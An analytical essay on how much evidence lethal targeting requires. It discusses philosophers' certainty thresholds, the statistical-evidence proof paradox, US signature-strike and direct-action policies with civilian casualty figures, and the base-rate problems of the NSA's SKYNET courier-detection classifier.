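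Above the floor, the required certainty depends on what would happen if a soldier held his fire. Schmitt and Schauss relay Haque's example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If he thinks they are about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he need only be reasonably confident. If he thinks they are about to attack a substantially larger number, a reasonable belief is enough. A reasonable belief might also be enough to attack an insurgent leader, provided the attacker cannot wait for better information. Haque might require near-certainty for an attack on a member who does only minor administrative work.

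The required certainty rises quickly as the stakes fall because, in Haque's view, killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent someone else from killing one. Suppose a fighter will kill one civilian if the soldier spares him. Under plain balancing, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so B = C and the required certainty is 0.5. If killing an innocent person counts three times as heavily as letting one die (the number is arbitrary), the required certainty rises to 0.75.

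Even with a heavier weight, the required certainty would fall below one half if enough lives were at stake. A fixed minimum therefore needs a separate justification. Haque's is that soldiers must not intentionally kill people whom they don't reasonably believe to be combatants.

A balancer would object that the floor can lead to more deaths. Imagine a truck driving towards a crowded market, with a 45 per cent chance that its driver is an attacker with a bomb that would kill fifty people. Haque's rule seems to forbid shooting him, although holding fire leads to more than twenty deaths on average. Haque can answer that soldiers must first accept as much risk to themselves as they need to reach the necessary certainty, for instance by blocking the road or approaching the truck. If they can't or won't, they must hold their fire. That won't satisfy someone who cares only about the number of deaths.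 But the objection is hardest to answer when soldiers have seconds to decide, as at a checkpoint, and people on target lists are more often at home. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque argues that a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant, except in rare cases.

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, agrees that there should be a threshold but defines it by the evidence instead of by anyone's belief. She proposes the preponderance standard, under which the evidence must show that the person is more likely than not a combatant. Her first reason is that relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. Such problems could arise in a headquarters, where an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may believe different things about the same file. Her second reason is that the standard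 weighs the right values against each other while leaving aside how many people are on each side. The simple rule sets the same threshold when the two mistakes are equally bad.

Ferzan also thinks Haque is double-counting when he brings in the difference between killing and letting die above the threshold. Even if this isn't double-counting, she gives the difference little weight because soldiers have special duties to one another. A soldier who lets a comrade die may be failing someone he has a duty to protect, which makes holding fire harder to excuse.

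The charge of double-counting is not conclusive, because the floor can exclude some attacks whatever they would achieve, while the weighting ranks the cases that remain. The argument about comrades applies only when comrades are in danger, and they may not be when the man on the list is asleep at home.

A more serious problem is that Ferzan's standard and Corn's third tier are so low. A force that attacked only people who were 51 per cent likely to be fighters would kill 49 civilians in every 100 strikes, on average. American courts use the preponderance standard in ordinary civil suits, often about money. Corn himself recounts *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the Supreme Court found that standard too weak for committing a man to a mental hospital indefinitely and required clear and convincing evidence. It is hard to see why killing a man should require weaker evidence than committing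 him.

A defender of the lower standard can argue that a fighter whom the force wrongly spares may go on to kill. The Texas case weakens this argument, because the man there had been arrested for threatening his mother, so a mistake in his favour also carried some danger. The better defence is that "more likely than not" is only a minimum. The attacker must still do everything feasible to verify the target, and if he can learn more by waiting, meeting the threshold doesn't excuse him from doing so.

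Two nominations with made-up figures show the disagreement, though Schmitt and Schauss in particular would resist the figures. Let C = 9 again. A force is 40 per cent sure that one man is a commander whose death would stop an offensive (B = 27), and 70 per cent sure that another is an ordinary fighter (B = 1). The balancing formula favours attacking the first man, because it requires only 25 per cent certainty, and sparing the second, because it requires 90 per cent. Ferzan's threshold gives the opposite result, as does Corn's standard for apparent civilians in a combat area. Outside the conflict area, Corn would spare both men. Haque would also spare both, at least if the second man poses no immediate threat.

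For planned strikes on people from a list, Haque's combination looks the most defensible. Planners usually have time to find out more, so a floor burdens them less than it does soldiers at a checkpoint. They also lose less by waiting when the target is less valuable. The case for a floor is weaker when an attack is imminent and only a strike can stop it.

### Is a score of 90 evidence about this man?

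The discussion so far has mostly treated the strength of the evidence as a single number. Suppose a system gives a man a score of 90 out of 100, and 90 of every 100 people with this score are fighters. He meets even the stricter threshold of 0.90, but it is less clear whether the force has learned something about him or only about people like him. Signature strikes raise the same question, as do the scores that unnamed Israeli officers say were used in Gaza.

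Philosophers of law approach the question through the gatecrasher case, which L. Jonathan Cohen made famous in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them have paid. The organiser picks a spectator and sues him for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. The chance that this man got in without paying is 50.1 per cent, which meets the civil standard of more likely than not. Yet most people think that the organiser should lose. If he could win this suit, he could also win against every other spectator, including the 499 who bought tickets.

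Raising the percentage doesn't seem to help. Even if 900 of the thousand had climbed the fence, it would feel wrong to make any one of the thousand pay on that basis alone, although courts accept eyewitnesses who may be less than 90 per cent reliable. In *Recent work on the proof paradox*, Ross surveys attempts to explain this and notes that the puzzle has practical consequences for DNA evidence.

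A force that attacks a thousand people with scores of 90 is in a position like the organiser's. It knows in advance that about a hundred of them are not fighters, but it doesn't know which.

*Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* defends the most natural explanation, that individual evidence is "about the individual" in a way that statistics are not. With only statistics to go on, the organiser has no more reason to sue this spectator than the one in the next seat, and might as well have picked the name at random.

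It is harder to say what "about" means here. One suggestion is that the man's act must have caused the evidence. A witness accuses him because she saw him climb the fence, whereas his climbing it doesn't explain why the organiser singled him out. Another, which borrows Robert Nozick's notion of sensitivity, is that the evidence would not have pointed to the man if he had paid. The witness would not have accused him, but the ticket count would have looked just as bad for him. Blome-Tillmann (2015), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both suggestions. He also argues that both imply that every wrongful conviction is somebody's fault, which is surely false. The evidence against an innocent man cannot have been caused by his guilt, so on the causal view any court that convicted him must have relied on the wrong kind of evidence. By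 the same reasoning, every mistaken strike in war would be the result of bad evidence, even though a careful attacker can be wrong.

The philosopher Martin Smith asks instead which mistakes would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, there must be a reason, such as that she lied or the light was poor. If the ticket count points to a man who paid, there is nothing to explain, because he just happened to be one of the 499 spectators who had paid.

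This test is useful for scores because the same number can come from very different records. Suppose the system gives two men a score of 90. The first phoned the mortar team shortly before each of its last six attacks. If he turned out to be a civilian, those calls would need an explanation. The second changes phones often, has relatives in the armed group and lives in a district where it recruits. It would not be surprising to learn that he is a civilian who repairs phones for a living.

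The usual reply is that all identification is probabilistic. A commander trusts an informant because the informant's earlier reports were mostly right, and trusts a drone crew because trained crews can usually tell a shell from a drainpipe. These judgments also rest on how often similar ones were correct, though nobody may have counted. With a scoring system, people can at least test it and measure its errors. It also becomes harder to insist that nobody may act on statistics when several independent ones point to the same man.

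In *Justice in epistemic gaps*, Ross (2021) argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistical evidence alone. He draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which any of several parties might have caused the harm and no evidence shows which one did. Refusing to decide can then be a serious injustice to the person harmed. Similarly, in war, a force that holds fire because it lacks evidence about a particular person may leave other people exposed to attack. But a mistaken killing cannot be reversed, whereas damages paid in error can be returned.

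The comparison with courts is also limited because an attack isn't a punishment and a lawful target need not have done anything wrong, so some of the reasons for rejecting statistics in a trial may not apply. Armies already act on predictions about groups, as in Corn's example of artillery firing at places where the enemy would probably be. Even a uniform is a kind of group evidence, since the attacker knows only that people who dress like this are nearly always soldiers. But a soldier puts on a uniform knowing that it identifies him to the enemy, and he can take it off. If the score of the man who repairs phones depends on his relatives, his district and his trade, he can't lower it by staying out of the fighting, although the law expects civilians to stay out in return for their protection.

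The probabilistic reply therefore refutes the claim that statistics are never evidence about a person, but it doesn't show that every score of 90 is equally good evidence. Haque's requirement that the evidence have enough weight helps distinguish between them. A high score based on a few background traits may fall sharply once someone learns the man's job. The six phone calls would be harder to explain away. An officer who sees only the score can't tell which kind of evidence it is based on.

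## What evidence did US drone strikes require?

The United States has carried out signature strikes, which target unnamed people who fit a pattern, since at least 2008. A "personality" strike targets someone officials have already named. The UCLA International Institute (2013) draws this distinction in its account of a lecture by Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who had just published a study of signature strikes.

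Knowing a man's name doesn't determine whether an attack on him is lawful. Officials can know who he is but be wrong about what he does for an armed group, or they can watch him fire a rocket without learning his name.

In the summer of 2008 President George W. Bush lowered the threshold for strikes in Pakistan. An official of his administration, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the result as "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard" and added, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." The council also relays the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account of how Barack Obama learned that some of the strikes he had authorised were signature strikes. The CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there, men associated with terrorist activity", but didn't necessarily know who they were.

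Obama let the practice continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he allowed the CIA and the military's special operations command to use it in Yemen. According to the blog Geographical Imaginations (2012), many of these strikes followed long surveillance of a "pattern of life" and were not sudden reactions to a threat. Analysts used video and software to trace people's movements and contacts, and they often had time to look for evidence against their first impression.

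Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, writes that the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes. His abstract, in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 per cent of them, or about 40 people, were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers, people whose identities the attackers could have known beforehand. This suggests that signature strikes were common but doesn't measure how common, because an intelligence agency may know the name of a junior fighter, and a strike on a named leader may also kill his guards.

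### Which patterns are enough?

The US government often justified its strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Heller replies that self-defence may permit a state to use force in another country but doesn't determine whom it may kill there. Each strike must still comply with either IHL or human rights law. He therefore examines whether each signature that officials and journalists had described would make a person a lawful target under IHL.

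He accepts some of them. People who are planning attacks, transporting weapons or handling explosives are taking part in the fighting or doing a fighter's work. Al-Qaeda compounds and training camps also qualify, though an attacker must still weigh the expected harm to any civilians inside.

These signatures are lawful partly because their descriptions already include a conclusion about what the crew saw. In a case of "men transporting weapons", the drone crew sees men lifting long objects into a pickup, and somebody has to decide that the objects are rockets and not pipes. Heller's approval of the category therefore doesn't settle how sure the crew must be that these men belong in it, the same question that arose with the man digging beside the road.

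Heller rejects other signatures outright. One is being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, which describes nearly every adult man there. Another is consorting with known militants, which their relatives, neighbours and shopkeepers also do. He also rejects armed men travelling by truck in territory controlled by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, where many civilians carry rifles, and a merely "suspicious" camp in such an area. Each is a proxy feature, a trait that an attacker takes as a sign of membership but that doesn't itself make anyone targetable.

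Whether the remaining signatures justify a strike depends on further facts. The armed men in the truck heading towards the fighting may be going to join it or to guard their own village. Someone training with al-Qaeda may be preparing to fight for it or may not have joined. "Facilitators" are harder still because the term can cover both a man who delivers bombs to an attack and one who lends money or finds lodgings. On the ICRC's reading, the lender is a civilian, but under the US law of war manual he may count as a member of the armed group. Heller concludes that some signature strikes comply with the principle of distinction, some violate it, and others require evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before it attacks.

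Several signatures together are strong evidence only if people outside the group seldom combine them. An intelligence officer could say that nobody relies on one signature at a time, and a man of military age who carries a rifle, travels by truck and meets known militants may seem far more suspicious than someone with only one of these traits. But in a valley that the group controls, an ordinary shopkeeper may have all four. An attacker can't know how rare the combination is among civilians without studying them as well as the fighters.

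Heller also argues that most, but not all, of the signature strikes that IHL permits would violate human rights law, which prohibits the arbitrary taking of life. The legality of a strike therefore often depends on whether there is an armed conflict where it takes place. The United States has long maintained that it is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and associated groups, so it judges these strikes by IHL, which is more permissive.

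### Standards above the legal minimum

American troops on battlefields such as Iraq's needed positive identification before they attacked. A card that commanders gave them in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. A soldier who lacked it was to ask the next higher commander for a decision. Positive identification doesn't require knowing a person's name. A pilot who recognises an enemy tank has it without knowing anything about the crew, so a signature strike can meet the standard too.

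Presidents added stricter rules, as a matter of policy, for strikes away from the main battlefields. Obama approved the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). Donald Trump replaced them with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). In October 2022 Joe Biden signed a third set, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. The government has released all three with passages blacked out.

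| Standard | Where it applied | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilian will be harmed | Who could allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Battlefields, under the rules of engagement | Reasonable certainty | No set level | A higher commander (2003 card) |
| Obama, 2013 | Outside "areas of active hostilities" | Near certainty | Near certainty | The president |
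| Trump, 2017, and again since 2025 | Counterterrorism operations abroad, under approved plans | Blacked out | Near certainty, with exceptions | Senior officials, or the president in some cases |
| Biden, 2022 | Outside "areas of active hostilities" | Near certainty of group membership; standard for identity blacked out | Near certainty | The president |

Near certainty is the stricter of the two terms, but none of these texts specifies by how much.

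### Near certainty in 2013

Under Obama's rules, an agency that wanted to kill a named person had to write a profile of him that noted gaps in the intelligence and any contradictory reports. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. A committee of deputies from the main departments then considered whether it could conclude "with confidence" that he met the policy standard, which required him to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The committee had to take into account credible information that cast doubt on whether he met the standard.

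The head of the agency could approve the nomination if the other department heads agreed unanimously and the president had been told. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided. At the time of attack, the operators needed near certainty that the individual was "in fact the lawful target", that he was at the place they meant to hit, and that they would not injure or kill any non-combatants.

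The published rules don't state what kind of intelligence would justify that level of certainty, as The Intercept (2016) pointed out when the government released them. A leaked Pentagon study is more specific about strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, before the rules existed. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, commanders had to confirm through two independent forms of intelligence that a man belonged to an approved terrorist group, and no intelligence could contradict this. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve the operation, and one dissent could stop it.

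Two independent sources are much stronger evidence than two reports that trace back to the same informant or phone. The ban on contradictory intelligence seems stricter than Obama's later rules, which told agencies to record contradictions but didn't make them automatically disqualifying. Krebs (2018), in *Rethinking Targeted Killing Policy*, asks how recent the evidence must be, as well as how unequivocal. Obama's rules required officials to review the approved names every year, so a man could in principle remain approved for months after the evidence against him was out of date.

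A separate section of the rules covered "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value individuals. The government blacked out much of this section, but the examples that are still readable are objects, such as stores of explosives and vehicles carrying bombs. Operators needed near certainty that a lawful target was present, but they didn't need to know the target's name. The rules therefore didn't abolish signature strikes, though they required agencies to use all reasonably available resources to establish a target's identity.

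Requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed could have restricted signature strikes more. Suppose a crew watches five men in a truck and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are fighters is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the truck carries no civilian, the crew would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each man. People who travel together are often all fighters or all civilians, so the judgments are rarely independent. But even then, the crew can't be more than 90 per cent sure that all five are fighters if it is only 90 per cent sure of each man.

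This protection works only if the analysts haven't already classed everyone in the truck as a fighter. Obama's rules don't count people as non-combatants if they are lawful targets as part of a belligerent party. An attacker who wrongly believes all five men belong to the group can sincerely report near certainty that no non-combatant will die.

In 2016 the administration treated Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria as areas of active hostilities, where the looser battlefield standards applied instead of these rules, as Human Rights First noted at the time. Elsewhere, an agency could ask the president to depart from an approved plan when a fleeting opportunity arose, or from the policy itself in extraordinary cases. These operations still had to be lawful.

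### What later presidents changed

Trump's 2017 rules moved many decisions down the hierarchy. Agencies proposed "operating principles" for a country or campaign, and once these were approved, commanders could choose targets within them. The president had to approve some proposals, such as those concerning a terrorist group not yet approved for attack, while the committee of deputies could approve others. A proposal didn't have to distinguish named high-value targets from other targets, so outsiders can't tell from the published rules how many signature strikes they allowed.

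The general rule still required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, but agencies could propose "variations". When Biden's officials reviewed the plans in 2021, they found that the principles for some countries often made an exception for adult men. According to Gulf News, commanders still needed near certainty that they wouldn't harm women or children, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. The exception weakened protection for the people whom a signature strike is most likely to mistake for fighters.

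Brett Max Kaufman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the 2017 rules stripped away even Obama's minimal safeguards. Thomas Bossert, who had helped write the rules as Trump's counterterrorism adviser, defended them as consistent with the law of armed conflict and suited to a real threat. He wanted critics to examine the results before replacing the policy. That was a fair request, but the reviewers had trouble getting reliable figures for civilian deaths.

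Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office and required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Under his 2022 memorandum, the president approved each named target himself. Attacking anyone else required a "variance", which the president could grant for a single operation or in advance as part of a country plan. According to Kokotakis (2023), the memorandum covered every country except Iraq and Syria when the government released it in 2023. Agencies could still use force outside these procedures to defend Americans or foreign partners from an actual or imminent attack.

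The memorandum required near certainty that a named man belonged to an approved terrorist group. The government blacked out how sure the operators had to be that their target was that man. The New York Times inferred from the length of the gap that the missing words were probably "reasonable certainty". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who had worked with the earlier rules, told the paper that such a standard would be notable after misidentifications such as the one in Kabul, where a drone strike killed ten civilians in August 2021.

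If the newspaper guessed correctly, the weaker standard applied to whether the operators had found the listed man. If, for illustration, near certainty means 95 per cent and reasonable certainty 80 per cent, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that the listed man is a member and that the operators have found him is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. Stronger evidence that he is a member could not raise that chance above 80 per cent.

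On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive giving commanders in Africa more freedom to decide whom to attack. A senior defence official told CBS News that the lower threshold could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes defended the change in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), saying the administration wouldn't let "Biden-era bureaucracy" stop troops from doing their job.

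The restored rules appear to remain in force as of December 2026. The White House also reports "no change" in the criteria for treating someone as a member of a group covered by the 2001 authorisation to use force. The choice of targets could still widen under the same criteria, because Biden's strikes typically concentrated on senior leaders, while the law, as the government reads it, allowed attacks on many others. Commanders' use of their new freedom is harder to check. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed drone strikes there despite official denials. The White House's account of American strikes in Yemen in 2025 mentions only the Houthis.

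The US applies a looser test, in familiar words, to its strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which began in September 2025. The Washington Post reported that the military's order does not require positive identification of any individual, only "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard belong to or are affiliated with a designated drug organisation. *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?*, published by Responsible Statecraft, quotes this passage and a complaint from Representative Adam Smith that Pentagon briefers never explained how slight an affiliation could be. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) printed the Post's report with a statement from a Pentagon spokesman calling it inaccurate. "Reasonable certainty" on a battlefield refers to a legitimate military target, but in these strikes it may refer to a man who has merely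 dealt with a smuggler. Many lawyers deny that the law of war applies to the boats at all. No algorithm is reported to have chosen the targets. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives the toll after one year, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another strike on 30 November.

### Who was killed

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 850 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia in the 17 years after the attacks of September 2001. In an estimate cited by The Intercept (2018), it put the dead at between 4,100 and 6,200 people, of whom 600 to 1,250 were thought to be civilians. On these figures, civilians made up about 10 to 30 per cent of the dead. That share includes bystanders as well as people the attackers mistook for fighters, so it doesn't measure how often people were wrongly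 nominated.

According to Human Rights Watch (2017), the US government acknowledged killing as many as 3,100 people in such operations between 2009 and 2016 but gave little information about who they were. The organisation's field research during the Obama administration suggested that American forces didn't always follow the near-certainty rule.

How officials classify the dead can hide mistakes. In Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence posthumously proved them innocent. Officials defended this as simple logic about who is likely to be near terrorists. The White House later denied that it treated every such man as a combatant. If the newspaper was right, the method reversed the doubt rule for the dead, and officials could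 have recorded five unidentified farmers killed in a signature strike as five militants.

Reporting requirements have varied too. The legible part of Obama's rules required agencies to report the number of combatants killed and describe any collateral damage. Biden's memorandum also required the identities of the dead, which would at least have prompted someone to check whether the pattern had led to the right people.

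The government's main defence was that its policies protected civilians better than the law required, as White House spokesman Ned Price told PBS in 2016. The policies did exceed the legal minimum for a battlefield. But Just Security argues that the law already expects a reasonable attacker with plenty of time to be close to certain. If that is right, the policies went less far beyond the law. An American official also claimed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Heller's abstract repeats the claim but doesn't give the number of strikes of each type. If signature strikes were ten times as common, they killed only a fifth as many wanted terrorists per strike.

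An observer watching a meeting from above may not be able to tell whether someone is arguing with militants or conspiring with them, as a strike in Yemen on 29 August 2012 shows. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, had publicly challenged al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians. Three young men came to his father's house looking for him, left, and returned at about five o'clock. Relatives told them to try the mosque after evening prayers. A drone strike killed Salem, the three visitors, and Salem's relative Waleed, a policeman.

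The family sued, alleging that this had been a signature strike. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, holding that judges could not second-guess such a decision by the president. Judge Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote separately that congressional oversight was a joke.

Near certainty didn't prevent mistakes either. In January 2015 a drone hit an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that officials had believed with near certainty, after long surveillance, that the site belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were there. They hadn't known who was inside. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda who they hadn't known was there.

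More recent figures cover a wider range of operations. The Pentagon acknowledged that its forces killed 153 civilians in 2025, excluding the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Zahn found that the military had still not accounted for dozens of that year's victims (*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026).

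## Can a low false-alarm rate still yield mostly wrong names?

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested whether software could find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from their phone use. Unlike the officials who described signature strikes, they estimated the share of non-couriers it would wrongly flag, and their best figure was 0.008 per cent. But Pakistan has tens of millions of phones and presumably very few couriers, so even a rate that low can produce a list on which nearly every name is wrong.

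### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of top-secret slides about this test. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The analysts started with a handful of phones that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers. These were all the selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person may have several selectors.

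The analysts worked from metadata, which records when and where people use their phones and whom they contact, but not what they say. They used it to calculate 80 features for each selector, covering daily routine, social contacts and travel. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more network cells than a typical Pakistani phone did. A companion set of slides, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists other behaviour that interested the agency, such as taking only incoming calls, often switching the phone off, swapping SIM cards or handsets excessively and making overnight trips. Analysts could also ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. All these features are proxies, and a cloth merchant may also travel from Peshawar to Lahore and back every other Sunday.

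The analysts' first detector compared each selector with the average profile of the known couriers and did badly. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, one version wrongly flagged 20 per cent of other people's selectors and another wrongly flagged 43 per cent. Random guessing would have flagged 50 per cent.

They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a selector, such as whether it appeared in more than a certain number of places that week, and then classifies it. The training procedure chooses the tests using labelled examples and varies them from tree to tree, and the trees' combined votes give the score. A forest can learn that a combination matters even when each part is common, such as frequent travel by someone who rarely makes calls.

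The analysts tested the forest with seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers belonging to known couriers. For each pair in turn, they trained the forest to distinguish the other six from randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, then checked whether it could find the pair they had left out. They measured false alarms on 100,000 random selectors, all of which they assumed to be non-targets. At a miss rate of 50 per cent, the false-alarm rate was 0.18 per cent.

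To find more training examples, the analysts then searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent at the same miss rate.

### From the false-alarm rate to the list

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that are wrongly flagged, and nearly all of the 55 million selectors here belong to non-targets. At a rate of 0.18 per cent, the random forest would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them, and at 0.008 per cent about 4,400.

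The number of real couriers on the list depends on how many there were in Pakistan, which the slides don't give. Suppose there were 100, each with one phone, and the forest finds half of them. At the lower false-alarm rate, the list then has 4,450 entries, of which 50 are couriers. The wrong-nomination share is about 99 per cent, even though the system correctly passes over 99.992 per cent of innocent selectors.

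In general, if b is the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate,

wrong-nomination share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b].

The first term in the brackets represents the incorrect names on the list, and the second represents the correct ones. When b is tiny, the second term is tiny too, so f must be even smaller for most of the names to be correct.

| False-alarm rate | Couriers in Pakistan (hypothetical) | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Couriers as a share of the list |
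|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.18% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 19% |

Even with 2,000 couriers and the better version of the software, about four in five entries would be wrong. Half the list would be right only if there were about 8,800 couriers, which seems like a lot for a leadership in hiding.

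The system in the invented town of 1,000 residents had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, more than 600 times SKYNET's best, but only 36 per cent of the names on its list were wrong. One in ten of the town's residents belonged to the armed group, whereas 100 couriers among SKYNET's 55 million selectors is one in 550,000. An error figure therefore means little without knowing which error it measures and in what population. This also applies to the figure reported for Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza.

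The NSA could have raised the cut-off score and accepted more misses. But if it still found 50 couriers and wanted nine in ten entries to be right, it could have only five or six false alarms in the whole country, or about one in ten million. A test on 100,000 selectors is too small to establish a rate that low. A single false alarm in such a test corresponds to 550 across Pakistan, and even a test with none would be statistically compatible with more than 1,600.

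The software can still be useful. With 100 couriers, picking a selector at random gives one chance in 550,000 of finding one, while picking from the list of 4,450 gives one in 89. Those odds might be very useful to an agency deciding whose phone to examine next, but they would be an appalling basis for deciding whom to kill.

### Could seven couriers support these figures?

The calculation so far assumes that the NSA's error rates are correct. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the technology site Ars Technica in 2016 that the rates were not credible. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were very few "known terrorists" to train and test a model on, and that a test on the same records used for training would be worthless.

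The second half of this objection applies only if the analysts trained and tested on the same data. They don't seem to have done so for the couriers, since they set each pair aside before looking for it. It is less clear whether they trained and tested on different random selectors. Ball put his case more carefully to SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good algorithm but said that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

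That is a stronger criticism, and the arithmetic supports it. With only seven couriers, the measured miss rate cannot be exactly half, and finding three or four of them is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate comes from a larger sample, but 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is just eight selectors. Chance alone could put the national total of false alarms anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700 instead of 4,400.

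The seven all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so a forest trained on six of them may find the seventh because they had similar routes and habits. It might do worse with a courier from another network. Each pair of numbers also doesn't necessarily belong to a different person. If one man used two of the seven SIM cards, the analysts were partly testing whether the forest could identify someone already in its training data.

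The results also depended on whom the analysts compared the couriers with. In early experiments with the average-profile detector, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were each 10 to 20 per cent at the cut-off that made them equal. The NSA analysts noted that performance was "much worse" against selectors that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, the population they had to search.

One of their shortcuts, assuming that the random sample contained no couriers, could overstate the software's errors. If Pakistan had 2,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 selectors would contain three or four of them, and the forest would have flagged about two. Two of the eight false alarms might then have been correct. If the country had only 100 couriers, the sample would probably contain none, and the assumption would not affect the result.

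### The journalist at the top of the ranking

After the tests, the analysts ran their software on all 55 million selectors. The slide marks the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" (presumably "probably") belonging to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. It describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an employee of Al Jazeera.

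Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group when The Intercept (2015) reached him. The slide lists his number in a US database of terrorism suspects, so the government had probably labelled him before SKYNET scored him. The slide includes no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him to broadcast. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

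Letters from bin Laden's compound also fit Zaidan's account. In 2010 bin Laden wanted his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary, but told them to stay out of the details of how it was run. He worried that the Americans might be monitoring Zaidan without the journalist's knowledge.

If the denial is true, the software flagged the wrong person while doing its task, which was to find phones that moved like a courier's. A journalist who travels to meet militants, and whose contacts are wary of phones, may leave the same traces as a courier. Most false alarms in a random sample may be people who only just pass the cut-off. A stricter cut-off would remove them, but it would not remove Zaidan, who was at the top of the list. The people most likely to stay on a stricter list by mistake are those whose work most resembles a courier's.

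The existing label made this harder to notice. The analysts presented Zaidan as an example of what their system could do. An analyst who starts from a file that lists a man as a member of al-Qaeda will see his high score as a success, and someone else may later take that score as confirmation of the file. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said that he had published every interview and that American officials could have asked for him in Islamabad at any time. He feared that the label meant "they can eliminate you".

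The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had them under surveillance. A random 500 would have included 0.64 on average, so the ranking did about 33 times better than chance. When the seven known couriers were the only positive examples, the top 500 had included five tasked selectors.

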